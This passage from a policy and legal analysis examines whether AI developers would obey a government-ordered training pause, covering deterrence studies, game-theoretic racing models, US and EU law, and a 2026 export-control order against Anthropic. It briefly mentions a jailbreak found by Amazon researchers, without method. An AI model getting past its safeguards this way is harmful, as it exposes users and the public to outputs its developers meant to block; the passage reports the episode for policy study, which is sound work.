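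All three still require somebody to detect the breach and decide to act, and a severe penalty can make action less likely. A minister who would readily approve a fine may hesitate to shut down a supplier that banks and government departments depend on.

### Why firms obey rules they could break

Inspectors are few and most fines are small, yet companies break far fewer laws than they would if they cared only about money. A second body of research attributes this to willing compliance. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and about half of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts legitimate (entitled to be obeyed) reported breaking fewer laws, and this mattered more than how likely they thought they were to be caught. Whether they saw the authorities as legitimate depended largely on whether the authorities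 had treated them fairly. Tyler asked individuals about everyday offences such as speeding and littering, so his results apply to a company only through the people who run it.

Research on companies has similar findings. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1991) compared the compliance of 410 Australian nursing homes with what their chief executives expected from breaking the rules. How likely and severe the executives thought punishment would be explained very little of the difference between homes. *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) surveyed 233 American firms and found that 89% could recall a penalty against another company and 63% had taken action after learning of such cases. But most of them were already complying for other reasons. News of a penalty mainly reassured them that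 competitors were not getting away with breaking the law, and reminded them to check their own procedures.

*Shades of Green* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2003) found some of those other reasons in a study of 14 pulp and paper mills in four countries. Managers worried about neighbours, campaigners and customers as well as regulators, and some mills did more than the law required. But the largest cuts in pollution came from expensive equipment that regulators had made the mills install. Such costly improvements needed a rule that bound competitors too, though social pressure could produce cheaper ones.

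A compliance officer can refuse to approve a training run, report it to the board, or leave a record that a prosecutor may later read. However, *Corporate Compliance Systems* (Parker and Nielsen, 2009) found that in large Australian businesses, managers' commitment, oversight and resources mattered at least as much as the formal compliance system. At a frontier developer, compliance staff would have little chance of stopping a run that the founders had decided to finish.

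Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite combined the two accounts in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which proposed a pyramid of penalties. A regulator starts with persuasion. Only if the company keeps resisting does it move to warnings, civil fines, criminal charges, suspension of a licence and finally its removal. Persuasion works better when the company knows that harsher penalties can follow. Threatening everyone from the start would antagonise firms that were willing to obey, and a regulator with only one drastic penalty would seldom dare to use it.

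The pyramid works better for a long relationship, such as the one between a developer and its embedded evaluators, than for an order to stop. Larch needs a little over two months to finish its run. An agency that spent three weeks on persuasion and six on a warning and a hearing would impose its first fine at about the time the model was ready. A pause law would have to let the agency start near the top of the pyramid, which would sacrifice some of the goodwill that the pyramid protects.

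Most of this evidence, like the wider record of company regulation, concerns rules that cost a firm a modest part of its income. It suggests that AI companies would obey reporting and testing rules without much threat of punishment. The only finding closely relevant to a pause is that firms accept expensive rules more readily when they can see competitors paying the same costs.

### Two companies deciding whether to stop

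Suppose Larch has one competitor, Rowan, and each must decide whether to halt for six months. The figures below are each company's gain or loss in billions of dollars, with Larch's first.

| No law | Rowan stops | Rowan races |
|---|---|---|
| **Larch stops** | 6, 6 | −1, 8 |
| **Larch races** | 8, −1 | 3, 3 |

If Rowan stops, Larch earns 8 by racing and 6 by stopping. If Rowan races, Larch earns 3 by racing and loses 1 by stopping. Larch therefore does better by racing whatever Rowan does, and the same is true for Rowan. Both race and earn 3 each, when they could have earned 6 each by stopping. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

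Suppose Congress now forbids racing, with a fine of $6 billion. Without good verification, a company that races has a 20% chance of paying, so the expected fine is $1.2 billion. Racing against a competitor that has stopped still earns $6.8 billion, more than the $6 billion from stopping, and both companies race. If inspectors in the data centres raise the chance of paying to 50%, the expected fine rises to $3 billion, and every payoff from racing is $3 billion lower than it would be without a fine.

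| Law with verification | Rowan stops | Rowan races |
|---|---|---|
| **Larch stops** | 6, 6 | −1, 5 |
| **Larch races** | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Larch now prefers to stop if Rowan stops (6 versus 5) but still prefers to race if Rowan races (0 versus −1), which is conditional compliance. The outcome is stable if both companies stop or if both race, so which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. With these numbers, Larch stops if it thinks Rowan is more than 50% likely to stop. Verification therefore helps both by making the fine more likely and by letting each company see that the other has stopped. If the chance of paying the fine rose above two-thirds, the expected fine would exceed $4 billion, and Larch would stop regardless of what Rowan did.

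Anthropic claims to be willing to stop on those terms. It wrote that if a system existed to verify that competitors complied, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other frontier developers did too. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes this along with the company's view that pausing alone would only change who was in front. If the claim is true, Anthropic's payoffs already resemble those in the second table, perhaps because it values avoiding a shared danger. But Anthropic risks little by making the offer, since nobody can test it until the others stop.

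*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, lists five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. Four correspond to figures in the tables: both companies gain a lot from cooperating (the 6), a company that stops alone loses little (the −1), a company that races alone gains little (the 8), and a race hurts both (the 3). The fifth is trust, which here is Larch's estimate of how likely Rowan is to stop. A fine changes only the rewards for racing, so a government could add to its effect by reducing the loss to a company that stops first, for instance by promising it public contracts.

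Real developers can also choose how hard to race. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams that gain speed by cutting back on safety. The first to finish wins, and the less careful the winner was, the more likely a disaster. The danger grows as the teams become more hostile to each other, and often as their number rises. It also grows when they know more about each other's progress, because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts more corners. By contrast, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make slowing down harder to sustain. An inspector might avoid both problems by confirming that a company had stopped without revealing how good its models were.

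Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to measure how much competition speeds up AI development. He models three companies as they progress from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if the companies race, and 69 months if a common rule, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, governs the share of compute each spends on making models more capable. The rule also lowers the chance of catastrophe, meaning loss of control over AI or a similar disaster, from 75% to 4.1%.

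The companies race because each wants the commercial prize and bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Gan finds that removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90% of the gap in risk. That share drops to 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, and it is lower still if he averages over the order in which he removes the two causes. When one company alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway.

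Gan takes his assumptions of 18 months and 75% from the AI Futures Project, and he sets the strength of the contest so that companies choose the racing speed he started with. The model therefore assumes that companies race rather than proving it. If they do race, the model shows that a rule binding all of them achieves far more than one company's restraint. Gan expects little from the White House Accord for the same reason. The Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six technology companies signed in September 2026, leaves each company free to choose its own speed.

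### Rival countries and a shrinking window

No court can fine the United States or China for breaking an agreement to pause. The main penalty is that the other country starts racing again. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks when this threat is enough to deter a violation.

In his main example, the country behind trails by six months. It advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already discovered. Both countries freeze the capability of their AI for 36 months while safety research continues. Either may start again in secret. Each government receives the following payoffs, before paying for inspections:

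| What the two governments do | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| It races in secret while the other stays paused | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while the other races | 0.6 |

Gan calculates these figures from the chance of catastrophe, the cost of development, and the values placed on survival and on strategic control over AI. He admits that there is no evidence to guide his choice of the last two. Without inspections, the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

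Suppose one country races in secret and the other finds out in time with probability *q*. If the other finds out, it restarts, and the cheater's payoff is 1.0 instead of 3.2. The average payoff from cheating is therefore 3.2 − 2.2*q*, which is no better than the 2.5 from an honest pause once *q* reaches about 32%. Detection can deter cheating without being nearly certain, but at 32% a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

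The inspectors have *w* months to find something, which is the time the cheat would need to catch up with the frozen leader. In the model, discoveries arrive at random at an average rate of *m* a month, so the chance of at least one in that time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For that chance to reach 32%, *mw* must be at least 0.383. At the start *w* is 12, so *m* must be at least about 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average.

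Inspections cost each country 27 × *m*, and each gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. Dividing 0.383 by that limit gives the shortest workable window, 6.89 months. If a cheat could catch up in less time than that, the inspections needed to deter it would cost each country more than it gained from the pause.

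The window shrinks because both countries keep building data centres during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that began in month 24 would have 16 times as many chips as one that began at the start of the pause. In his model, this makes its research four times as fast. The capability gap would be the same, but the country behind could close it in 5.74 months. Its catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the two governments would no longer agree to continue the pause.

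That date is very sensitive to the inputs. The agreement lasts until month 31.8 if inspections cost half as much, and never starts if they cost twice as much. A two-month delay in restarting brings the end forward to month 10.9, as does compute that doubles every three months. Verified safety research of equal strength on both sides extends the agreement to month 25.5. If the country behind has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up, and no agreement is possible at the original cost of inspections. When Gan replaces his chosen risks of catastrophe with those from the 75% scenario, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

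The 18.9-month figure is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The reason the window shrinks is more reliable than the figure, and it suggests a way to keep the window open longer. Gan treats the growth of compute as fixed, but an agreement could limit it, for instance by banning new data centres.

Gan also leaves out the conflict between governments and their own companies, because each government in his game decides whether its country pauses. A government that cannot make its companies obey has less to offer in a treaty. If an inspector discovered a secret training run by a company that had deceived its own government, the other side could not easily tell whether the government had broken the treaty or had been deceived.

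### Whether a domestic pause would hand China the lead

Opponents of a pause argue that if American companies stop, Chinese ones will overtake them. The American lead is short, rarely more than six to twelve months by Amodei's estimate. Hürriyet Daily News cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that models anyone can download trail closed ones by about four months on average, and one of the open models it names comes from the Chinese company Moonshot.

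But a six-month halt need not use up a six-month lead. A developer that learns mostly from the leader's discoveries slows down when the leader stops making them. In Gan's main example, this diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted. If it relied entirely on its own research, it would catch up in six months, and if it also had the leader's compute, it would be ahead after 4.4 months. The first case offers little support for the objection to a six-month pause, while the last supports it fully. Gan cannot say which case is closest to the truth, because he derived the 81% from the AI Futures Project's 12-month figure and nobody has measured that share directly.

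Falling behind for a time might not be decisive either. In the same example, the follower overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months, but the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first, soon after it restarts, because its research is much faster. How reassuring this is depends on what a country could do with a temporary lead.

The objection is stronger against long restrictions that bind only one side. When Gan adds a racing foreign rival, a domestic cap on monthly risk raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 97%. A rule that makes researchers use older models, as the AI Futures Project's nine-month wait does, raises it to 87%. Both slow the leader most when its AI is most capable, so the rival catches up and both countries run dangerous programmes at once. A 12-month halt at the start, with the freed compute used for safety work, lowers the chance from 80% to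 29%, assuming the first country to finish can remove the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the halt lowers it only from 99% to 94%.

A government could make a longer pause safe by protecting what its companies know. In the model, halving diffusion lengthens the longest safe halt from 12 months to about 15, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter instead lengthens it to 13.5. Tightening security would be easier during a pause than during a race, since a paused company has engineers to spare.

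The argument about China also affects whether American companies would obey. Directors who believed that a pause was helping a foreign rival would see less reason to respect it, and officials who believed the same would hesitate to punish them. Lifland's provision for resuming development if China seems determined to race would make the law easier to accept, but it would also give every company under the pause a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress.

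## Legal analysis: whether a government could order a pause

A company is more likely to obey an order that its lawyers expect to survive in court. In the United States, Congress could pass a statute requiring a pause, the president or an agency could order one under an existing statute, or the companies could agree among themselves to stop. Congress very probably has the power to require a pause. The president probably could not order a general halt to training under present law, and companies that agreed to stop would risk years of antitrust litigation.

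### Orders under existing statutes

Brookings found no federal or state body with clear authority to halt the training of large models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, was an awkward candidate because its job includes keeping companies competing, and a moratorium would have them stop and restart together. Two statutes give the president much broader powers over business.

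The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other contracts and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defence. An administration could try to present a pause as an allocation, for instance by reserving data centres for defence work so that no chips remained for large training runs. That might work for a few data centres that the armed forces wanted to use, but the Act is poorly suited to a general halt because Congress wrote it to get things made. The Act also bars the president from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless the material is scarce and essential to defence, and less disruptive measures could not meet defence needs.

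President Biden used the Act in a 2023 executive order to make developers report their safety test results. *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* (Rinehart, 2024) found no clear provision in the Act for stopping a model that an American company builds in the United States. President Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, but a later president could try to revive the reporting duty. That would help the government learn about large training runs, even if it could not stop them.

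The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) has much stronger wording. It lets the president "prevent or prohibit" a wide range of transactions after declaring a national emergency. But the threat must come wholly or largely from outside the United States, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the powers cover only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Neither condition is easily met when an American company trains its own model in Texas. The government could cite the company's foreign shareholders and the danger from Chinese AI, but stopping American developers would be a strange way to respond to a Chinese threat. Rinehart adds that the Berman Amendments, which protect the exchange of information from such orders, would make it hard to shut down computer programs.

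The leading case on IEEPA is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs on goods from almost every country, citing the Act's power to "regulate" importation. Six justices held that this power does not include tariffs. Their shared reasoning was mostly textual: the Act lists many powers without mentioning tariffs or duties, and a tariff raises revenue, which none of the listed powers does.

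Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the sections of the ruling in which Chief Justice Roberts applied the major questions doctrine, as The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) points out. Under that doctrine, the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political significance. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. Independent Women's *SCOTUS Snapshot Learning Resources v Trump* (2026) therefore overstates the ruling when it reports that the Court applied the doctrine. The doctrine is still law because of earlier cases, including *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), but Roberts's statement that it has no exception for emergency statutes had only three of nine votes.

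The decision does not rule out every use of IEEPA against AI development. The six justices cited blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the Act allows, and declined to define the outer limits of the power over imports. A president could therefore more plausibly ban imports of AI chips, many of which come from Taiwan. That would slow the growth of compute but would not stop the use of chips already installed.

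A ban on training would probably fail because it lacks a foreign connection, before a court reached the major questions doctrine. If a court did reach the doctrine, the three dissenters in the tariff case might not side with the government. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for them, wanted to exempt foreign affairs from the doctrine, and a training run in Texas is harder to describe as foreign affairs than a tariff is. Export-control law, the basis of an order to an AI company in June 2026, covers the transfer of technology to foreigners and gives the government no general power over domestic training.

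### An order with no statute behind it

A president might claim that the Constitution itself lets him act in an emergency. President Truman did so in April 1952, during the Korean War, when he ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills as steelworkers were about to strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no such power.

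Courts still use the test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in *Youngstown*. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, doubtful when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act goes against what Congress wants. Truman's power was weakest because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it. A pause order without a statute would fall in the doubtful category if Congress had been silent, and in the weakest if Congress had deliberately refused the power. The order would take less from a company than a seizure does, but it would still set a rule for private industry, which the majority regarded as Congress's job.

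When the government seized the steel mills in 1952, the companies complied, went to court the same night, and won 55 days later. A frontier developer that doubted an order's legality could likewise stop training and then challenge the order in court. Stopping first would make a better impression on a judge.

### What Congress could order

Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce comfortably covers frontier models that companies sell nationwide. A statute that expressly authorised a halt to training would also remove most of the difficulty under the major questions doctrine. Its wording would still matter because, since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to the agency that enforces it. If Congress let a regulator halt any model that posed an "unacceptable risk", as in Amodei's outline, each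 halt could lead to a lawsuit over what that phrase means. A limit of 10^26 operations would leave much less room for dispute.

Companies would probably also invoke the First Amendment, arguing in part that software is speech. Rinehart treats *Bernstein v. United States*, a 1990s case about export controls on encryption software, as the leading authority. But the appeals court withdrew its 1999 opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and never replaced it. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a safer precedent. In that case, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but accepted that the government may consider what the code does when it runs.

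Brookings instead argues that the First Amendment protects the receipt of information, so a company that had lawfully gathered data might have a right to train a model on it. Brookings calls this argument good but untested.

The government would answer both arguments by saying that a training run is conduct, and that a cap on computing operations applies regardless of what the data or the finished model expresses. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which concerned a man who burned his draft card, the government may restrict conduct that carries a message if it has an important reason unrelated to the message and restricts no more speech than it needs to. The Supreme Court used a similar standard in January 2025 when it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it barred from the American market. A compute cap would probably pass such a test.

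A ban on research would be much more vulnerable in court. The draft treaty behind Plan S would prohibit some work on more efficient training methods. If Congress enforced that by forbidding scientists to publish their results, it would be restricting speech because of its content, and courts presume that such laws are unconstitutional. A capability limit could raise the same problem if it depended on the content a model could produce, for example on how persuasive its arguments were.

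The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and a rule that leaves property almost useless can count as a taking. The closest precedent for a temporary halt is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the water. Landowners argued that a complete ban on using their land, however short, was automatically a taking. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that a court must weigh the owner's loss, the expectations on which the owner invested, and the nature of the government's action. The majority suggested, however, that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

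A six-month pause on training seems mild by comparison, because the developer could keep selling its existing models and use its chips to serve customers. The developer would have a stronger takings claim if the pause lasted for years and it still owed suppliers tens of billions of dollars for chips bought mainly for training. Even then, the usual remedy for a taking is money, so a company with a good claim would normally have to stop training first and sue for compensation afterwards. The prospect of paying might still make a government less willing to prolong the pause.

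### How long the courts and agencies would take

If a statute left the limit to an agency, the agency would normally have to publish a draft rule, invite comments, respond to them and issue a final rule, which usually takes effect at least 30 days later. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules and found they took about four years on average. An agency can skip the comments if it has good cause, such as an emergency, but companies could challenge that decision too. Congress could avoid most of the delay by writing the first limit into the statute and letting the agency change it later.

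Larch, three weeks into its forbidden run, could then ask a judge for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the order while the case continued. The judge would consider whether Larch was likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that money could not repair, how that harm compared with the harm to others, and whether an injunction would serve the public interest. Larch would argue that it could never recover a lost lead. The government would reply that once Larch had finished a dangerous model, someone could copy or steal it, and a later victory in court would not undo that.

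Judges have granted some such requests and refused others. One suspended the government's 2010 halt to deep-water drilling within weeks. In May 2026, another judge refused to put part of his judgment against Google's search business on hold during an appeal, because Google had not shown imminent harm of this kind, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

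A government that loses in court can also keep its rule in force while the case is appealed. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the lower courts that found the IEEPA tariffs unlawful put their own rulings on hold, so the tariffs continued until the Supreme Court decided. That decision was almost nine months after the first ruling, which came in May 2025. A six-month pause could therefore run its full six months before the courts finally ruled it illegal, or a judge could suspend a lawful pause for most of that time.

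Congress can shorten the uncertainty. It sent challenges to the TikTok law straight to one appeals court, and the Supreme Court ruled less than nine months after the president signed the law. A pause statute could do the same with tighter deadlines, and could delay the pause until the courts had ruled. But companies would then know the date in advance and could hurry to finish their largest training runs before it.

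### An agreement among the companies

Companies that would stop only if their competitors did might prefer to arrange a pause themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes this risky, because it prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company that stops on its own faces little risk under the Act because it has made no agreement. When competitors agree, courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement, including agreements to restrict output, are illegal "per se", which means courts condemn them without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a joint pause has the form of an agreement to restrict output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

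Suppose Larch and its rival Rowan signed a contract to halt development for six months. Their customers would wait longer for better models. If a court treated the contract as illegal per se, it would not hear evidence that the next models were dangerous, and customers who proved a loss could collect three times that loss.

The rule of reason might not protect them either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies. But he doubts that a company's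 general counsel would want to spend years in litigation to find out.

He also points out that a pause is more likely to hold if the companies make firm commitments, notify each other, allow verification and punish anyone who defects, but that each of these features also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. Better drafting cannot easily solve this problem. Of the schemes that Alaga and Schuett describe, a voluntary pause under public pressure is therefore the safest legally, but also the least likely to hold. A formal agreement carries the most legal risk. The shared auditor falls between the two, because each developer signs only with the auditor, but one developer's failed test still cuts the others' output.

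Some lawyers think the law gives companies more room to coordinate. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that the law protects agreements to prevent a catastrophe as "ancillary restraints", meaning restrictions that support a larger legitimate project. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* suggests that companies invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. That would be much easier to defend, but it would not give companies the mutual assurance they wanted from an agreement.

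A lawsuit filed in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026 already tests part of this question. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of paying customers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's September essay. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026), and they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

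Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something. The Legal 500 describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's contracts had held back innovation in search. The judge dismissed the claims because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. Subscribers who say they missed out on a better chatbot may face the same difficulty. A signed and verified pause would give later plaintiffs a much stronger case on both points.

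Government guidance could reduce the risk, but the agencies have issued little. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*, and took comments on a replacement until 21 May 2026. Since June, officials have mostly made remarks at public events. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, then in charge of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern, and his department was considering new guidance. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI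 & Antitrust* (2026) whether companies needed clearer guidance.

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that agency guidance and letters govern only how the agencies use their own discretion. Courts may find them persuasive, but customers and state attorneys general can still sue. The same article distinguishes sharing technical warnings, which the agencies have long accepted in cybersecurity, from coordinating the pace of development, which comes much closer to restricting output. This distinction explains how OpenAI's chief lobbyist could say his company needed no waiver to discuss safety with rivals, while Amodei asked for one.

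A statute would remove most of the antitrust problem. Felstead notes that if Congress ordered Larch and Rowan to stop, neither would be conspiring by obeying. Encouragement from officials would not give them the same protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity without authority from Congress. A pause brokered at the White House would therefore need a legal basis.

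The Defense Production Act may offer a limited route to a pause. Section 708 allows companies to make voluntary agreements for national defence under government supervision, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims for actions taken under those agreements. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. An administration that regarded uncontrolled AI as a threat to national defence could try to sponsor a pause this way without a new statute. Joining would be voluntary, so the agreement would make conditional compliance legally safer without adding any penalty for refusal.

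### What the European Union could order

The European Union's AI Act already covers frontier models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on them since August 2026. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to American companies that offer such models in the EU.

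The Commission can demand documents and obtain access to a model to test it, either itself or through experts it appoints. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw the model from the European market. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

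None of this amounts to a power to stop training. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. A developer that plans to sell in Europe has some duties before then. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can happen during training, and its risk assessment must cover risks that arise from development. The Commission could warn such a developer that it would never allow the finished model into Europe, and the prospect of losing that market might persuade the company to stop. It would have no such leverage over a company that built a model in the United States and kept it for its own researchers.

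The rules on internal use are less clear. The Act's preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes in some circumstances, but also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A company could reasonably contest any attempt to apply the Act to an unreleased model. As in the United States, a court challenge would not suspend the Commission's decision unless a judge ordered a suspension.

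European competition law also covers private agreements to hold back technology. Clubic reports that carmakers cooperated on cleaner exhaust systems, then agreed not to clean emissions beyond what the law required, and the Commission fined them about $1 billion. The maximum fine for such a cartel is 10% of worldwide turnover. Based on its 2025 revenue, Anthropic could owe up to $459 million for agreeing with competitors on an unlawful pause, more than three times the $138 million maximum for defying the Commission under the AI Act.

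## Cases: when regulators ordered AI companies to stop

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models. Several lawyers doubted that the department had the authority to do this, and Anthropic disputed the department's reasons, but the company withdrew both models from every customer in under five hours. Data protection regulators in Italy and Ireland had earlier got OpenAI, Meta and X to suspend a service or a use of personal data. None of the four companies had to stop building models altogether, so these cases are only partial evidence about whether compliance could enforce a pause.

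### Friday 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strict safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to selected organisations that use it to find weaknesses in their own software. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

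That week, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on Thursday and then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

Senior officials met on Friday morning. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports their claim that they had spent a day trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A person close to Anthropic said that officials first asked for Amodei at about noon and were speaking to him within 75 minutes. At 1 p.m., according to Axios's source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security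 threat without describing it. Amodei joined three calls and argued that the jailbreak was narrow. Both models were still available when the deadline passed.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could access either model "until further notice", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was complying but disagreed that a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

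The two sides disagree about what happened that afternoon. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the model or pull it. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything and had received no details (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warned that almost all the public information was second-hand and that much of it came from people with an interest in the outcome.

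On either account, though, Anthropic kept the models on sale after officials asked it to withdraw them, and withdrew them only when legally ordered to. Its view of the jailbreak had not changed, so the legal order made the difference. The episode does not show whether Anthropic obeyed because it was the law or because of the penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison for a person who wilfully breaks export-control law.

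Anthropic had been more accommodating about a smaller request some weeks earlier, when the government asked it to cut off one foreign telecommunications company's access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly. Losing one customer did Anthropic little harm, but it would not withdraw its flagship model on the basis of a phone call.

### An export without anything leaving

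Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce often sends such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

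According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other regulates goods and technology that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. A further rule treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a Canadian on a work visa in Anthropic's office as well as a customer in Paris.

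The weakest part of the argument was the claim that using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the source code or the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

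The government could answer that a foreign laboratory can distil a model by training its own on a very large number of the model's answers. According to the Harvard Law Review, this argument is unlikely to succeed, because the regulations do not treat the release of object code, the machine-readable form of a program, as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

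The order also used a regulation about particular countries to restrict all foreigners. Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, later testified that an "is informed" letter needed no interagency review (S&P Global, 2026).

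Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the legal framework was at least plausible. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, had a copy of the letter and told Herrera and Nolan that it stood on "very shaky legal ground".

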